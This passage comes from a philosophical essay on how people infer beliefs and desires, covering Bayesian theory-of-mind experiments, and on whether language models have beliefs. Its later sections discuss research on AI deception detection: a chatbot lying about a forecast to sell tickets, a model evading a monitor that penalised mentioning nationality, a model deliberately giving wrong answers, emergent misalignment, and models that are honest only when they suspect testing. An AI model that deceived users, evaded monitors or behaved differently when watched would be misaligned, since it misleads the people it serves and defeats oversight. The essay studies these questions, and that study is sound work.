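Both groups could make sense of the punishment, since harsh punishment is reasonable if the act was very wrong and otherwise suggests that the authority is unfair. A third group knew nothing about daxing but believed that the authority was just, and they came to agree with the people who had thought daxing wrong from the start. The wrongness of the act and the fairness of the authority can trade off in explaining a punishment, much as belief and desire do in explaining an action, so people who are sure of different things will reach different conclusions. The same study found that simulated observers who followed Bayes' rule became divided in the same way, so the disagreement need not involve bad reasoning.

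### The library and the food trucks

These experiments asked about goals or motives, but people watching the umbrella man also have to infer a belief. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) introduce the problem with a student called Harold, who walks across campus on a Sunday morning and finds the library locked. We would probably say he wants a book and wrongly believes the library is open. But he might be almost certain it is closed and want the book so badly that even a small chance is worth the walk. This second explanation is more plausible if he goes at midnight on a Saturday than at noon on a Tuesday, when anyone would expect a library to be open.

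If Harold arrives after hours carrying a book due back tomorrow, a third explanation is more plausible. He probably knows that the library is closed and has come to put the book in the night drop box. His walk to the door is the same in every case, so we use the hour to infer what he is likely to believe and the book to infer what he is likely to want.

Baker and his colleagues tested how people make such judgments by showing volunteers animations of a hungry student on a campus seen from above. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots for them. In one animation, the student leaves his office and can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

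Viewers rated on seven-point scales how much he liked each kind of food, and how strongly he had believed at the start that the hidden spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. They judged that he liked Mexican food best and had thought the Mexican truck was probably there, although it never appeared on the screen. He had walked past the Korean truck, which showed that he hoped for something better, and then turned back from the Lebanese truck, which showed that it wasn't what he had hoped for.

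The computer model used Bayes' rule to make the same judgments. It started by treating many combinations of likes and initial beliefs as about equally probable, counted each step the student took as a small penalty, and updated his beliefs according to what he could see. For each scenario, the researchers compared the model's ratings with the average ratings of sixteen viewers. The correlation was 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs, where 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rose and fell in exact proportion. When they changed the model so that the student always knew where every truck was, the correlations fell to 0.67 and 0.11.

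Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, give a fuller analysis covering 73 scenarios. Their viewers appear to be the same sixteen people, so the similar results don't amount to an independent confirmation. They compared the full model with three simpler ones:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
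| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Rules linking his movements directly to the viewers' ratings | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The last row is awkward for the theory because a handful of rules that involve no reasoning about minds, such as "he moved towards it, so he thought it was there", matched the viewers' judgments of belief as well as the full model did. But the rules did much worse on desires, and worse in a second experiment. There, 176 people knew which food an agent preferred but couldn't see where the carts were, and had to work out their positions from the agent's route. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, against 0.61 for the rules, even though the researchers had refitted the rules. The two experiments together are good evidence that people consider beliefs, desires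 and the effort of acting in combination.

Beliefs were harder to match than desires in the food-truck experiment. Baker and colleagues suggest this is because movements often directly show what a person wants. When someone reaches for a glass, we can see that she wants a drink, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in it.

A limitation that matters more for the philosophical question is that viewers could only say how much the student liked three trucks and what he expected to find in one parking spot. They could not answer that he hated Mexican food and always walked towards what he hated. In five of the original 78 scenarios, no combination of likes and beliefs made the student's behaviour efficient, and the 2017 analysis left these scenarios out. They had produced most of the model's largest errors in the 2011 results. The experiments therefore show how people choose among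 sensible explanations, but not why they consider only sensible ones, because the researchers built that restriction into the model and the questions.

Baker and colleagues don't claim that people consider every combination of beliefs and desires. An observer could begin with a rough guess about someone's beliefs, use it to infer the desires, and then use the desires to improve the guess. In the umbrella example, we might assume that the man has seen the same sky as we have, and reconsider that assumption only if he does something odd.

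### Recent extensions and a complication

Later studies have found similar results with more complicated tasks. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, asked 100 people to watch a player collect keys from closed boxes to reach a gem, and to rate statements about the player's beliefs, such as that there was a red key in box 1. Their model's correlation with people's answers was 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for beliefs. The correlation for beliefs depended on the prior. It was 0.92 when the researchers treated each statement as equally likely to be true or false, but 0.86 when they treated every arrangement of keys as equally probable. They had no independent way of knowing which prior people were using, so part of the model's success comes from choosing the prior that fitted people's answers.

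In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), viewers saw someone move blocks and judged which of two arrangements the person was trying to build. A model of this kind reached a correlation of 0.88. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), participants knew what people wanted and instead inferred how close those people were to each other. They inferred a closer relationship when an action left people more vulnerable to one another.

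Some of our priors come from earlier inferences of the same kind. *Theory of mind on demand* describes interviews in which one person said that her best friend believed in green issues because the friend campaigned for them, and another said that children intend to save money because they want independence. Someone who has already decided that her neighbour is vain will easily believe that his umbrella is for show. Relying on that judgement saves time, but if it is wrong, it can affect everything she concludes about him later.

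When people describe what someone believes, they tend to mention the beliefs that best explain the person's actions, which may not be the ones the person is most likely to hold (Ying, Hillel and colleagues, 2025, *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*). A man with an umbrella almost certainly believes that it has a handle. He is less certain to believe that it will rain, yet if someone asked what he was thinking, we would mention the rain. In the study, 41 people watched a player search boxes for keys and ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how natural it would be to say them. The probability of each statement, given what the player had done, had a correlation of only 0.36 with the rankings. A measure of how well the belief explained the player's actions had a correlation of 0.81. This measure combined the chance that the player would have acted differently without the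 belief and the chance that the player would have acted that way with it, adjusted for how ordinary the belief was.

The researchers had deliberately chosen statements that were all plausible, so probability could do less to distinguish between them. A combination of how probable a statement was and how much it would tell a listener also reached 0.68. The result therefore adds a step to the Bayesian account without overturning it. After we work out roughly what someone thinks and wants, we mention the belief that made the difference. When we settle on "he expects rain", we may have dismissed the rival explanations, or we may only have picked the most useful thing to say.

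### Whether observers are right

The student in the food-truck animations was a shape on a screen with no favourite food, so viewers who said that he wanted Mexican could be neither right nor wrong. The correlations measure how closely the model matches people's judgments, and the match could be perfect even if people were badly mistaken about one another.

Baker (2012), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, calls what observers do "explanation by rationalization" and says that the theory doesn't assume people really act rationally. Baker and colleagues think observers are probably accurate about someone walking towards food, where people plan well, but may overestimate how rational people are in other situations. This could explain why we are surprised when experiments show people making inconsistent choices between gambles. Radkani and colleagues likewise note that the motives observers attribute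 to an authority need not be its real ones.

We have some reason to trust our ordinary priors, because we use them to predict what people will do and we notice when we are wrong. Someone who thought that everyone carried umbrellas for shade would often be wrong about when people would carry them, and would presumably learn from it. But this kind of correction can't distinguish between theories that predict the same behaviour. Someone who took all of us to be self-defeating would make the same predictions as everyone else, so neither experience nor natural selection could have made that view less common. The fact that almost nobody holds it therefore isn't evidence that it is false.

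How much observers can get wrong also depends on what beliefs are. Bennett ended his paper by asking why his method for reading minds should lead to true conclusions, and left the question open. An animal's behaviour might be a reliable sign of inner states, or having a belief might just be behaving in a suitably complex pattern. He imagined discovering that thousands of separate mechanisms in an animal's brain produced the pattern, each linking one input to one output, with nothing in the brain responsible for the whole. He was sometimes strongly inclined to say that the animal would still have the belief. If it would, observers who had identified the pattern correctly could not be wrong about the belief, whereas they still could be if beliefs are inner states.

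## Attributing beliefs and desires to language models

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word, or part of a word, that might come next. Developers first train it to predict existing text and then adjust it to give replies that people rate highly. A chatbot writes its replies by picking probable words one after another. We explain these replies by beliefs and desires as readily as we explain why a man took his umbrella. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who decides that Google's model Gemini is confused because it thinks the project uses a different software tool. This explanation helps the programmer decide what to add to the next request, and by Dennett's test it may also be true. The test is harder to apply when a model gives a false answer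 and we want to know whether it believes what it wrote.

### Three explanations of one false answer

Suppose a company uses a chatbot to sell tickets for an open-air concert. In its instructions, the company gives the model a forecast of almost certain rain and tells it to sell as many tickets as possible. When a customer asks about the weather, the model answers that the evening will be dry. It may have misread the forecast and believe what it wrote. It may expect rain and want the customer to believe otherwise. Or it may have taken the instructions as an invitation to play a pushy salesman, and written the salesman's lines without meaning to mislead anyone.

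The answer is the same in all three cases, but we would expect different behaviour in other circumstances:

| What we change | It believes the evening will be dry | It wants to mislead the customer | It is playing a salesman |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organiser asks whether to hire a marquee | It advises against one | It recommends one | It gives whatever answer suits the character |
| The customer already has a ticket | It still forecasts a dry evening | It has no reason to hide the rain | It stays in character |
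| The customer has seen the forecast | It rereads the forecast and corrects itself | It changes its story, perhaps by calling forecasts unreliable | It stays in character |
| We ask it to drop any role and give the forecast | It still forecasts a dry evening | It forecasts a dry evening if the customer might find out | It forecasts rain |

As with the umbrella, these tests work only if we hold the rest of the model's psychology fixed. A model that wanted to deceive people and suspected it was being tested might advise against the marquee too, or claim that it had only been playing a role. A cautious enough deceiver could look like an honestly mistaken model in every row, but it would then gain nothing from knowing about the rain.

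Smith and colleagues add that a model's false answer may be only a habit. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, and then play in the garden. It has misled its owner, but it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, it probably isn't thinking about the owner's beliefs. A bluffing poker player, by contrast, would act differently if she thought her opponent could see her cards.

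The same question arises about a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have been trying to fool the monitor, or it may just have picked up a habit of criticising those applicants. Researchers could test this by telling it that the monitor was off and seeing whether its summaries changed.

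### When the context changes the belief

Smith and colleagues asked how to test a deception detector, a method for telling whether a model is trying to deceive people. Such a test needs examples that researchers have correctly labelled as deceptive or honest, and they argue that we don't yet have suitable ones. They adopt Dennett's criterion for having beliefs.

To apply the intentional stance, we need some idea of what the system wants. With an animal, we can usually assume that it wants to eat, flee, fight or mate. We have no such list for language models. Developers train them to predict text, but it doesn't follow that they want to predict text. Similarly, natural selection favours foxes that leave more descendants, but foxes don't think about how many descendants they will have.

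We could instead find out what a model believes in one conversation and use that to judge what it writes in another, but the second conversation may change the belief. Two of the paper's examples look alike because in each the instructions tell the model that it is something it isn't.

In the first scenario, from a set of tests called MASK, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, and described its own upright posture and steady voice. The answer counts as dishonest in MASK because it contradicts the instructions. Smith and colleagues think the model was more likely writing fiction. When they told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it almost always answered as Gemini. When they asked it who would probably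 write such instructions, it often suggested an AI safety researcher.

In the second example, the instructions identified Gemini as Qwen, a rival model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and it was very hard to make it stop without convincing evidence or special tricks. Instructions to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the original instructions probably changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was false but honest.

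The difference between "you are" and "pretend you are" counts against the suggestion that Gemini was just following instructions. But the evidence is still only what the model wrote about itself, and a model might take "you are Qwen" as an instruction to keep up the claim whatever anyone asks. Smith and colleagues point out that we can't clearly distinguish what a model says from what it does if it only converses. If a model can use a web browser, we could ask it to look up how much text it can process at once and see whether it opens Google's documentation or Qwen's.

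Asking can also create the doubt we are trying to detect. A model may not have considered whether the bunker was real until someone mentioned role-playing.

Other apparent lies may be attempts to follow instructions. Researchers gave models a multiple-choice question about viruses, added that a correct answer would help the user to make a biological weapon, and asked for a single letter. Google's smaller model Gemma often gave a wrong letter, which looks like a lie told to prevent harm, but then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. This explanation makes it hard to see the wrong answer as an attempt to deceive the user, unless Gemma was trying to deceive but could not avoid revealing it.

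Sometimes a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the reasoning includes a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept this as good evidence of deception. However, a detector tested only on such cases might miss deception that a model didn't write down.

They also accept that some questions about belief have no answer. Someone who has left a keycard at home may believe that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the house, and there may be no fact about which of these the person believes. This indeterminacy is mild because any of these beliefs would lead the person to look at home. The three explanations of the ticket seller's answer differ much more, and they predict different things about the marquee.

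### Inner representations and dispositions to act

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs and desires at all. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models have inner states that represent the world, but that it is still an open question whether the models have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

Their main example of inner representation is a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a probe, a simple program that tries to work out the state of the board from the activations alone. It classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers altered the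 representation of the board, the model's moves changed. The model also played equally well after an opening move left out of its training.

Goldstein and Levinstein think that writing text can count as the kind of action that beliefs and desires require, since a person who could act only by writing could still have them. Programs that use language models to write software provide stronger evidence, because they divide a task into steps, run tests and revise the plan when a test fails. We naturally say that such a program believes the fault is in a certain file and wants to fix it.

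Three reasons have been given for caution about attributing beliefs and desires to a language model. A user sets the model's goals, it may start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and its training may have left it with a mix of tendencies and no settled priorities. The first reason seems weak, because Dennett's chess computer also got its goals from other people, as employees often do. The second isn't much stronger, since a person with amnesia can still believe that it is raining.

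The third is more serious. Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to see its actions as different means to one end. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Or perhaps one stable desire, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied answers, and the model sometimes writes things it doesn't believe. The second reply works only if we can say in advance what would please the user. Otherwise we are choosing the desire to fit whatever the model wrote, as we could with Dennett's lectern.

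Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, reach a more confident conclusion about language agents, which combine a language model with a memory and a procedure for making plans. Their example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that researchers built in 2023. A program records each resident's observations in English, picks out the important ones, and gives them to a language model, which writes a plan for the next day. One resident began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do, and used their suggestions.

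Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the main theories of belief and desire to the agent. If beliefs and desires are dispositions to act, the agent has the right dispositions. If they depend on interpretation, attributing beliefs and desires about the party to the agent makes sense of a long list of otherwise unrelated conversations. The agent also has inner sentences that play the roles of beliefs and desires, much as Fodor's theory requires, though they are in English and anyone can read them. The main exceptions are theories on which conscious experience is part of belief or desire, for example that to want something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it. On those theories, an agent without experiences might have no desires or be only a borderline believer.

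The argument is strong if the agent is the whole system, including its memory. If someone replaced the stored sentence about the party with one about a chess tournament, we would expect different conversations the next day, so the sentence helps produce the agent's behaviour. It is less clear that the underlying language model wants a party, because the model writes plans for every resident of Smallville, including those with other goals, as a novelist might.

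### Whether usefulness is evidence

Interpretationists hold that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that are well explained by beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that interpretationists can therefore treat behaviour that attitudes explain well as direct evidence that language models have attitudes. Other philosophers need a further argument to infer attitudes from such behaviour.

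List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks Dennett's criterion makes agency depend too much on the observer. He therefore treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency and not as its definition, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to. We believe in gravity because it explains how things move, and List thinks we have the same kind of reason to believe that a system is an agent if we can best explain its behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it. A complete account of the system's algorithm wouldn't count against this, just as an account of someone's neurons doesn't show that she had no reason to vote as she did.

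In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) accept that we may find it useful to describe a model in terms of beliefs and goals, but argue that this doesn't show it really has them. That claim needs independent support. People see pursuit and fear in an animation of moving triangles and circles, and they attributed sympathy to the early chatbot ELIZA, which relied only on superficial tricks. This illusion may get stronger as chatbots improve. Freire and colleagues also describe the intentional stance as a practical strategy with no implications for what a system is really like. That description fits Dennett's 1971 paper better than his later view.

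ELIZA shows how easily we attribute minds, but nobody could have used its supposed sympathy to predict much of what it would write next, so it fails Dennett's test however many people it fooled. List's argument needs the same emphasis on prediction. Behaviour is evidence of belief only if it would be less likely without belief. A language model's fluent conversation is weak evidence, because the model has learned from a vast amount of text by people who had beliefs and might well sound like a believer whether or not it had beliefs itself. Finding and correcting its own mistakes over a long programming task is much better evidence, because it is hard to see how a system could do this without keeping track of the state of the code.

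### Predicting sixteen answers from one belief

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) measured how well attributions of belief predict what language models do. Its definition comes from "What does ChatGPT want?" (Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, 2025). The definition resembles Dennett's test, but requires only that an interpretation predict a system's actions well enough, not that it be the most predictive. Read literally, the definition would attribute two rival sets of beliefs to the same system if each predicted its actions well enough.

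The experiment used 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, the researchers asked for sixteen separate responses. Some were probability estimates, and others were decisions, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. The researchers then tried to explain all sixteen with a single number between 0 and 1, the model's credence.

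Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's credence, a single number, from some of its responses and used it to predict the others. They required that a higher credence always make the corresponding action more likely. Without any such restriction, finding a number that fits the behaviour would prove nothing, because one number can encode any pattern of behaviour, just as some combination of goal and belief will fit anything a system does.

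The method worked well for the most capable models. It scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure of how often it ranked responses correctly, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It also predicted decisions in an area, or about a kind of choice, that the researchers had left out when fitting it. Weaker models were much less predictable. A bet that wins two points if a patient is ill and loses one otherwise is worth taking whenever the chance of illness is above a third, but a weaker model might require a higher credence to accept such a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in another way. The strongest of the three models the researchers examined on this point, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to following such rules however they presented the choice.

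This is good evidence that capable models have something like stable credences, at least about questions of this kind. But the experiment kept desire fixed by telling the models what to value, and it set the scale of the credences by assuming that their reported probabilities were right on average. Suppose a model gave every event half the odds it reported, and cared twice as much about missing it as it was told to. It would make the same choices and reports as a model that believed the odds it reported and had the values it was told to have. We prefer the ordinary interpretation for the same reasons as with the umbrella man.

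Smolin and Wilder also tested whether the believer is the model or a particular conversation. They had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict answers given after another, though usually less well. This gives some support to the idea that each conversation is a separate agent, but these agents share many of their beliefs.

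### Reading and altering beliefs inside a model

Researchers can record every activation in a language model, which nobody can do with a brain. Goldstein and Levinstein think this makes the question easier to answer for people who take beliefs to be inner states than for interpretationists. A probe might show, for instance, whether the ticket seller treats "it will be dry" as true.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used probes on models playing historical figures. A model playing Darwin, for example, should assert that light travels through an invisible aether, as educated people believed in his day. The researchers trained their probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, and scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They also ran two behavioural tests. In one, they presented a false claim as the model's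 own statement, told the model that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it defended the claim. In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

They compared several ways of changing a model, including training it on 300 answers in character and a fuller course of character training based on a description of the person's outlook. For comparison, they studied a model that had become generally malicious after training on bad medical advice, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The results below are for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

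| Training | Shift towards "true" on the probe | Defended the false claims | Reasoned from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Fuller character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first model spoke fluently as Darwin and the other characters, but usually withdrew their false beliefs under mild pressure, often without leaving the role. When a claim was both true and acceptable to the character, the model defended it 65 per cent of the time. The probe and the behaviour both suggest it was mostly playing a part. The other two models look more like believers. But the last row involves different claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

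Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may respond to how plausible or coherent a statement is rather than to whether the model believes it. They checked it against behaviour. For the models trained on answers in character, the chance of defending a claim rose from about 7 per cent when the claim's probe score was one standard deviation below average to 27 per cent when it was one above. This connection with behaviour is real but weak, and since it is part of why we trust the probe, we should doubt the probe if it ever conflicted with everything else a model did.

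A reliable probe of this kind would still answer only part of the question about the ticket seller. If it showed that the model treated "it will be dry" as false, we could rule out an honest mistake. But deceivers and actors both write things they don't believe, so to tell them apart we would need to find out whether the model was trying to change the customer's beliefs. Smith and colleagues warn that there may be no single internal sign of such an aim. The chess program had none for its habit of getting its queen out early.

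*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a general method for identifying beliefs, desires and intentions in a model. Researchers list what common sense takes these states to do, then look for an inner state that does exactly one of these jobs. This is close to Lewis's way of defining mental terms. The paper argues that in standard cases we can't rely on current tools to find such states because of "ecological worries", roughly doubts about whether laboratory findings hold in a model's normal use. Freire and colleagues add that a probe may find information the model never uses.

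Altering a model's inner state is a better test than reading it, because we can see whether anything else changes. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) compared giving a model more examples in the prompt with adding a fixed pattern to its activations (steering). One formula, based on Bayesian updating of a belief, predicted the effects of both, which suggests that they may act on the same thing. But the formula fitted average behaviour better than individual responses, and steering had no clear effect on some models.

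*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers steered a model's activations towards a different belief that should not change its prediction of the next symbol. For example, suppose a machine first prints 0 or 1 at random, then prints only 0s or only 1s, depending on a hidden setting. Two observers who disagree about the setting will give the same odds for the first symbol but expect different symbols afterwards. Probes could still detect the change to the activations in later layers, particularly when the researchers intervened in the second half of the model. When they intervened in earlier layers, the model more often undid the change.

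Someone who looked only at the next prediction would have missed this difference. But the two beliefs should lead to different predictions later, so the two interpretations don't fit *all* of the model's dispositions equally well. The same is true of most of these experiments. They help us discover dispositions that a model hasn't yet shown, which is useful when one false answer has several explanations. None of them has found two models with exactly the same dispositions but different beliefs.

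Researchers have also tried to give a model a known belief by training it on invented documents that take some falsehood for granted. If this works, they can label the model's later statements as honest or dishonest with more confidence. According to Smith and colleagues, a 2025 study by Slocum and others found that the method works in some cases but fails in others, especially when the falsehood is implausible. To check whether the model has acquired the belief, researchers have to use the same tests of belief as before.

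### Predictions about new situations

AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepts that the intentional stance explains what people ordinarily mean by an agent, but doubts that it can support arguments about the dangers of AI. Those arguments often claim that a system will do something disastrous that it never did in testing, because it has the wrong goal. Shah asks why, if having a goal just means being predictable from the intentional stance, the predictions should stay reliable in situations unlike any we have observed. So far, they have succeeded only in cases where no disaster happened. He thinks we need further evidence, such as evidence about how the system works inside, trends across systems, or the kinds of system that training tends to produce.

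Dennett's test can fairly be read as covering new situations, since it concerns everything a system is disposed to do. On that reading, a good record of predictions can't establish that a system passes. Smolin and Wilder's results are encouraging because their method worked in areas they hadn't used to fit it. But the step from kidney disease to Werewolf is much smaller than the step from a test to a situation in which a model has real power.

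Suppose a model has given honest answers in every test. It may want to be honest, or it may want to seem honest whenever it thinks someone is testing it. Both interpretations fit the record, but they attribute different dispositions to the model, so this is underdetermination and not indeterminacy. We may not want to settle the question by waiting to see what the model does when it thinks nobody is checking. If researchers found that its honesty depended on an inner state that tracked whether it was being tested, and that altering that state made the honesty disappear, they would have good reason to accept the second interpretation before the model had lied to anyone outside the laboratory.
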